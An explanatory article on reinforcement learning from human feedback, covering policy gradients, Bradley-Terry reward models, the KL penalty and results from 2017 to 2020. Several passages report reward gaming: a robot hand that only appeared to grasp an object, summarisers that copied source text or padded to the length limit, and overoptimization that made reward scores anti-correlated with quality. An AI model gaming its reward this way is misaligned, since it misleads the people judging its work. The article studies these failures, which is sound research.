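# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it fine-tunes language models and why it needs so many human labels

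## How text generation is set up as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In its standard form for language models, people read several responses that a model has written to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices and can then score any response. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT late that year, and it became a standard stage in building chat assistants. Each choice takes a person time to read the responses, and large projects have used millions of choices.

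### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used for early RLHF experiments, had 50,257. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its $T$ tokens:

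$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the response tokens before it.

The model learns its probabilities in pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, sometimes trillions of tokens, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that it gives high probability to each next token in that text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably answer questions. If it is given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible piece of text (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *RLSR* (2025) also reports that base models often repeat the input or extend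 it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers continue training the model on prompts paired with example responses. They keep the pretraining objective but usually apply it only to the response tokens, so the model learns to predict the response and not the prompt. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by hired annotators. After SFT, the model answers that the capital of France is Paris.

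A model fine-tuned on example responses is still learning by imitation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Good example responses narrow this gap but do not close it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the remaining gap to the training objective, which does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose the example response is "The capital of France is Paris". The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 at the end of the sentence, the penalty is 4.6. The penalty is also 4.6 if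 a model gives the opening "The" a probability of 0.01 because it is more likely to begin with "France's capital is", although no reader would object to that wording.

Stiennon and colleagues add two more causes. First, imitation trains the model to put probability on every example in the training set, including the carelessly written ones. Second, during SFT the model always predicts the next token of a human-written text, but in use it continues its own text, where an early mistake can lead to a passage unlike anything in the examples.

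Writing examples is also difficult in practice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, observe that there is seldom one correct response when it comes to tone, politeness or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. Examples also show the model what to do but, as Lambert notes, not which responses to avoid. Learning from comparisons requires a method for training a model on judgments of its own text, and reinforcement learning is one such method.

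### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning studies an agent that improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action. It receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that starts out switching the heater on and off at random and gradually finds that heating a cold room earns more reward. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over one episode:

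$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. Every term here has a counterpart in text generation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, lists them all. The table shows them beside the thermostat example.

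| Term | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room temperature | The prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | The next token |
| Policy | The rule for switching the heater | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Transition | The room warms or cools | The chosen token joins the end of the text |
| Reward | 1 whenever the room is within 2°F of the 70°F target, otherwise 0 | Usually 0 until the response ends, then one score for the whole response |
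| Episode | One run of trial and error | One response, up to the end-of-text token or a length limit |

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model has so far written "The capital of France is". The state is the prompt plus those five words. If the model picks "Paris" next, the new state is just the old text with "Paris" added to the end. Stiennon and colleagues used this setup for summaries. The model generated one token per time step and received a reward only for the complete summary. The discount factor was 1, so the final score counted in full at every step.

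The environment in text generation is therefore trivial, because each action fully determines the next state. As Yang and colleagues put it, all the randomness is in the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that the learner has no dynamics to explore. By contrast, a walking robot has to learn how its legs respond to the floor, and a thermostat has to deal with the physics of a room it does not control. Trainers can also return to any point in a response by feeding the partial text back into the model, and they can generate dozens of responses to one prompt using only more computation.

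The number of possible actions is still large. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had the model continue a passage by 24 tokens. With 50,257 options at each position, that allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations. A policy that began from random parameters, as policies in classic reinforcement learning do, would almost never produce a readable sentence to be rewarded for. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to Basics* that RLHF can still work because, after pretraining and SFT, the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so nearly everything it samples is at least sensible text. This is why reinforcement learning comes last in the pipeline. Trainers also try to preserve what the model already knows, usually with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

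### One token or one response as the action

Papers on RLHF describe the same training process in two ways. In the token-level view, shown in the table above, a 200-token response is a sequence of 200 actions. In the whole-response view, the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, where a player pulls a lever once and collects a payout. The "context" is the prompt, which the model receives before it responds.

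The two descriptions coexist in InstructGPT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit, in which a random customer prompt comes up, the model responds, the environment returns a reward and the episode ends. But InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which in language model work treats each token as an action. *From r to Q* (2024) uses both descriptions and separates them by notation, with $x$ and $y$ for prompts and responses and $s$ and $a$ for token-level states and actions. Many other papers follow the same convention, so the symbols are a quick way to tell which view an equation belongs to.

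The two views agree more than they differ because of the product formula for $\pi(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Making a response more likely is the same operation as making each of its tokens more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Treating the whole response as one action therefore leads to the same training step as treating each token as a separate action, provided the only reward is a single score at the end, without discounting. The training steps differ when a method uses a quantity that varies within the response.

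In the token-level view, a trainer can apply the KL penalty to each token and can also add a value function, usually another neural network, which estimates from each partial response how high the finished one will score. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewarding individual tokens as well, because a bandit policy maps a prompt directly to a distribution over whole sentences and so leaves out how a language model builds them.

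Treating the whole response as one action is simpler and takes less memory, and Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether it performs worse. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value network. PPO also has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on the value network's estimates (near 0) or on the reward the response actually received (at 1). On models based on Llama 7B, with a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, $\lambda = 1$ earned the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. The team then trained on whole responses with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and base model. They concluded that modelling partial responses was unnecessary for learning from preferences.

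Their tests covered summaries and chat replies, which are short. Yang and colleagues report that methods without a value network have since become the default for language models generally, but that recent variants of PPO clearly benefit from one on long chains of reasoning, where a single score at the end is a weak signal. The bandit description also fits less well when a model runs code or searches the web, because the model gets back text it did not write, so the next state is no longer just the old text plus the chosen token. Lambert expects that discounting, which RLHF has almost always left out, may become useful again in such settings.

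### The policy gradient

Supervised training has a target text to move towards. Reinforcement learning has only a score for something the model wrote, and a bare score does not indicate how to change several billion parameters. The policy gradient turns the score into a direction. For a single prompt $x$, write $\theta$ for the parameters and $R(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The expected reward is

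$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Training should move $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum runs over every possible response, which nobody can compute. The chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and hence $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. With that substitution the sum becomes an average over responses that the model itself would write:

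$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

A trainer can estimate the gradient of the model's average reward by sampling. The model writes some responses, and each one receives a reward score. For each response, the trainer computes $\nabla \log \pi$, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. The trainer multiplies each of these gradients by its response's reward and averages the results. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the trainer doesn't have to differentiate it, so it can come from a program, another model or a person.

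The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and a baseline reduces the noise. Let $b$ be any number that does not depend on the sampled response. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting $b$ from the reward therefore leaves the average gradient as it was. The result is REINFORCE with a baseline, which updates the parameters after each sample by

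$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage: how much better the response did than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

In one example, the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model has two possible responses, "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "Lyon" with probability 0.4. "Paris" earns a reward of 1 and "Lyon" earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.6, which serves as the baseline. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The logit for "Paris" must therefore exceed the logit for "Lyon" by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. For simplicity, these two logits are the only parameters, and the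 step size is 1.

Say the model samples "Paris". The advantage is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The derivative of $\log \pi(\text{Paris})$ is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ with respect to the "Paris" logit and $-0.4$ with respect to the "Lyon" logit. So the "Paris" logit goes up by $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and the "Lyon" logit goes down by 0.16. The gap between them widens from 0.405 to 0.725, and the probability of "Paris" becomes $1/(1 + e^{-0.725})$, or about 0.67.

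If the model samples "Lyon" instead, the advantage is $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$, and the same calculation raises the "Paris" logit by 0.36 and its probability to about 0.75. The baseline lets the model learn from a wrong answer, because without it the reward of 0 would make the update zero.

| Sampled token | How often | Change in "Paris" logit, no baseline | New probability of "Paris" | Change in "Paris" logit, baseline 0.6 | New probability of "Paris" |
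|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60% | +0.40 | 0.77 | +0.16 | 0.67 |
| Lyon | 40% | 0 | 0.60 | +0.36 | 0.75 |

The average change in the logit is 0.24 with or without the baseline, which matches the derivation. The baseline cuts the variance to a quarter, from 0.0384 to 0.0096.

In real training nobody knows the expected reward, so trainers estimate it. Ahmadian and colleagues describe two estimates that take little computation. One is a running average of all past rewards. The other, leave-one-out, takes several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If four samples are three "Paris" and one "Lyon", each "Paris" has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of 0.33, while "Lyon" has a baseline of 1 and an advantage of $-1$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and many laboratories now use,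 compares responses within a group in much the same way. Real training also never changes logits one at a time, because all text shares the same parameters. A step that favours "Paris" here slightly shifts the answers to other prompts, so trainers keep the steps small. Ziegler and colleagues used step sizes of around 0.00001.

### The same credit for every token

Most responses are longer than one word. Suppose the model writes "Sure! The capital of France is Paris." Counting each word and punctuation mark as a token, and adding the token that ends the text, that makes ten actions. The reward is again 1 and the baseline 0.6. Because the logarithm of the response's probability is a sum over tokens, the update is a sum as well:

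$$(R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{10} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The multiplier of 0.4 is outside the sum, so it applies equally to all ten tokens, including "Paris", "Sure" and the exclamation mark. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes giving every token in the sequence the same advantage when some are mere filler.

Tokens with the same advantage can get updates of different sizes, because a token that was already nearly certain has little room to become more likely. At step size 1, a sampled token's logit changes by the advantage times one minus the token's probability. For example, if the model opens with "Sure" 30% of the time and follows "capital" with "of" 99% of the time, the logit changes by 0.7 times the advantage for "Sure" and 0.01 times the advantage for "of".

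| Token | Probability before the update | Change in its logit if the answer is "Paris" | Change in its logit if the answer is "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.30 | +0.28 | −0.42 |
| "of" | 0.99 | +0.004 | −0.006 |
| The city named | "Paris" 0.60, "Lyon" 0.40 | +0.16 | −0.36 |

Updates hardly change the logits of grammatical filler such as "of", but they change those of optional filler a lot. One correct answer raises the logit of "Sure" by more than that of "Paris", although the greeting had nothing to do with the reward. This error cancels over many samples. If "Sure" makes no difference to which city follows, 60% of its updates are +0.28 and 40% are −0.42, so they average zero. Any single update is still noisy, and averaging out the noise takes more samples.

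In the token-level view, *OPPO* (2026) defines a token's ideal credit as the change in expected reward from just before the token to just after it. In the example, the expected reward stays at 0.6 from before "Sure" until after "is", then rises to 1 at "Paris" and stays there. "Paris" would therefore get a credit of 0.4, and the other nine tokens would get none.

These expected values are not known for real responses, so they have to be estimated. PPO tries to estimate them with a value network. VinePPO, a method covered in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), has the model finish the response several times from each partial text and averages the rewards, which multiplies the amount of text the model has to generate. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) give the value function privileged information in its prompt and report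 that this assigns credit more accurately and improves the policy faster. REINFORCE and GRPO do not estimate these values and apply one signal to the whole response.

### A reward that no formula supplies

So far, we have taken the reward as given. That is reasonable for the capital of France, since a program can check whether the answer contains "Paris". A program can also check a sum with a known result or run tests on a piece of code. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Most requests to an assistant can't be checked this way. For example, two summaries of an article can both be accurate while one is plainly more useful, and a program has no reference answer for which one that is.

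Earlier projects used a formula as the reward, training models by reinforcement learning to raise their ROUGE scores. ROUGE, long the usual measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Policy gradient training raises whatever reward it is given, so a model trained on ROUGE learns to increase this overlap, which corresponds poorly to human judgements of quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries better after training on human preferences than after training on ROUGE.

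Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that when human judgement defines a task, the only way to learn about the reward is to ask people. But people couldn't feasibly score every response, because each of their training runs had 2 million episodes, and each episode produced a new response that needed a score. At 30 seconds per response, that would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for a single run. So people judge a small share of the responses, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the rest.

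## 2017 to 2020: learning a reward from human comparisons

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Language models inherited this arrangement from research on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents towards goals that a person can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as a backflip. Here too, people could not supply every reward. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second, which would take one person 23 weeks to watch full-time. The team judged that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

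Their system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acted in its environment, and a standard policy gradient algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system periodically showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person marked one clip as better, called a tie or answered "can't tell", which took three to five seconds on average. In the third, the reward model trained on all the choices so far and scored the steps that nobody had watched.

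On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 choices per game gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained by the same algorithm using the game's real score as its reward, because annotators gave it credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

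The backflip is the best example of the method, since no ready-made reward existed for it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned it from about 900 choices. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant one.

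Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, wrote that a person had to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. The settings for the Atari runs imply a somewhat higher figure. Annotators compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each clip 25 time steps long, so they saw up to 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

Christiano and colleagues calculated in their paper that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. But in a separate account, Leike and two colleagues, all co-authors of that paper, wrote that the number of comparisons still had to come down before the method could handle real-world problems. The $36 estimate also depended on judgements that took a few seconds each, and reading and comparing two pieces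 of text takes longer.

Two failures from this work recurred later with language models. One appeared in a test of offline collection, where the team gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, on the starting model's behaviour. Online collection gathers labels on the current model's behaviour as training proceeds. With offline labels, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and its predictions were wrong for the behaviour that the agent developed later.

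In the other failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators judged the hand from the camera's viewpoint and rewarded it. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for choices because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Ziegler and colleagues later tried ratings from 1 to 10 for text, but good annotators often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each response, and the usual way to get one from choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

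The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$. The probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose summary A scores 1.5 and summary B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. It predicts 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

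Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because only the gap between them matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. In the 2017 work, a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps, whereas a language reward model usually gives one score to the whole response.

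To fit the scores, trainers minimise a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions are poor. For a response $y_w$ that the annotator chose and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if the annotator chooses B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability given to the actual choice. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If 73% of annotators choose A, the two balance, because $0.73 \times 0.27 = 0.27 \times 0.73$, and the gap stays at 1. The reward model therefore learns how large the gap should be from how often annotators disagree.

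If everyone always chose A, the loss would keep falling no matter how large the gap grew. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability then becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap}) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95% and is 71% for a gap of 1.

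Trainers build a reward model for text from a language model, because scoring text requires understanding language. They replace only the final layer, which produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces a single number. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs for only one pass through the labels, to avoid overfitting to so little data. They also asked annotators to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two, because a person can judge several responses after reading the prompt once. The formula stays the same except that the denominator has four terms.

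### The KL penalty

A reward model is only trustworthy on text similar to what the annotators judged. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to such text. Ziegler and colleagues, who took the idea from earlier research on dialogue, subtracted it from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the frozen starting model, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.23. A response that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical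 and positive otherwise, and is measured in nats.

The penalty also preserves variety by discouraging the policy from writing the same high-scoring response every time. In the style experiments below, annotators judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. Without it, one model continued a story with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

The policy that earns the most penalised reward has an exact formula. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

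$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\rho) + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the first equation, the starting model cancels out:

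$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The table applies the formula to a prompt with only two possible responses, where the better one scores 1 point more.

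| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Final probability of the better response, from 50% | Final probability of the better response, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

With $\beta = 1$ and two equally likely responses, the policy writes the better one 73% of the time, which is also the probability that people prefer it under the Bradley-Terry model. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 88%. The last column shows the effect of the starting model. If it rarely writes the better response, a strong penalty keeps that response rare, and a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. This is another reason to start with a good supervised model.

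Actual training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on a known reward, for which they could estimate the best possible policy by sampling. After 2 million responses, the model still fell significantly short of that policy, but longer training mostly closed the gap.

A programming error during the same project showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the policy close to natural text. Annotators were instructed to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only those, in fluent English, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

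### Style and summaries with GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues applied these methods to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and annotators from Scale AI picked the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". Annotators preferred models trained on only 5,000 labels, collected offline, to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 labels were not meaningfully better, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons against the 5,000-label models. Collecting labels online made no difference either.

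Part of the explanation may be that GPT-2 had already learned to recognize sentiment during pretraining, so the labels did not have to teach it from scratch. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy using an automatic classifier of positive and negative product reviews as the reward, but annotators still preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels in 77% of cases.

Summaries were much harder. The team collected 60,000 labels for each of two datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Annotators preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But the models had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. They copied selectively, skipping greetings and other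 preamble, so Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers".

The advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model with supervised fine-tuning alone. Still, annotators preferred the first three sentences of the source to the copying models' summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

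The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) adds that annotators want to work quickly, and that they could do so by selecting whichever summary copied from the source. The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same response out of four:

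| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

Agreement between authors and annotators was low on both tasks, yet only the summaries went wrong. The middle rows suggest why. On sentiment, annotators agreed with the authors at least as often as with each other, as one would expect if they understood the task but made random mistakes. On summaries, they agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as one would expect if they shared a rule that the authors did not. This evidence is only suggestive, given margins of error of 2 to 5 points, but it is consistent with the copying. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but it only teaches a reward model a shared shortcut more thoroughly.

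It was also unclear how much the additional labels helped. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model 79% of the time but lost to the 30,000-label model 60% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the results were noisy, since training runs varied and repeating them with human annotators was expensive.

Online collection helped with summaries. Ziegler and colleagues began with a set of labels, then kept sending the current model's summaries to annotators and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Annotators preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to those of an offline model trained with the same number of labels. The paper's introduction gives the preference rate as 71%, but its table of results gives 64%. For news summaries, the rate was 65%.

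Collecting labels during training made their quality harder to control. Annotators typically had to return each judgement within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality limited their results, and proposed collecting labels in large batches between training runs.

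### Closer supervision of annotators

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, carried out this plan in 2020. They used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and focused on Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences makes a poor summary. They collected 64,832 comparisons, close to the earlier 60,000, but each was a choice between two summaries instead of four. The biggest change was in how they worked with the annotators.

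OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a workforce of about 80 contractors, who were paid by the hour rather than by the summary so that they had less reason to rush. New recruits did paid practice comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. For each comparison, contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then recorded which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

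On a sample of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because people choosing at random between only two summaries would agree half the time. But in 2019 annotators had agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with each other, and that difference had now disappeared.

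Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgement per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. The team also tried removing the choices that annotators were least sure of, but this made the reward model less accurate.

Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, but part of that came from length, since annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the limit. After a correction for length, the figure was 65%. The policies also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all the human labels were for Reddit posts.

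Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) have since reproduced the results outside OpenAI. They rebuilt the whole pipeline with Pythia, a family of openly available models, and documented more than 20 implementation details. As in the original work, quality rose with model size. Their models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

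It is less obvious why labels collected in batches worked in 2020 when offline labels had failed in Pong. In *On learning to summarize*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that the KL penalty made the difference, because the 2017 system had none. This is probably part of the answer but can't be all of it, because the 2019 models had the penalty and still did worse on summaries with offline labels. The 2020 labels were also not strictly offline. The team repeatedly trained policies, sent their summaries to annotators and retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. According to the 2020 paper's breakdown, more than a fifth of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning.

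Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days. The training comparisons took thousands of annotator hours. Even 2,000 hours would work out to almost two minutes per comparison, compared with three to five seconds for the clips of 2017. The project used about 12 times as many labels as one Atari game but took at least 400 times as many hours of human work.

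Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether comparing summaries was the best use of the annotators' hours. The test would have meant paying annotators to spend the same time writing summaries, then training a supervised model on them. Their supervised models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, many of which were careless. The experiment therefore shows that training on comparisons by trained annotators works better than imitating ordinary Reddit users, but not that it works better than training on summaries the annotators could have written for the same money.

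### Too much optimization

The 2020 project also measured what happens when training optimizes a policy too strongly against a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. The policy ended 3.8 nats from the supervised model with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19 nats with 0.05. Other policies moved much further, one of them to 250 nats. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

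At first, more optimization made the summaries better, as the reward model predicted. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while annotators' actual preference levelled off and then fell, an effect called overoptimization. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human judgement, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had predicted rewards around the 99th percentile of those for human-written summaries.

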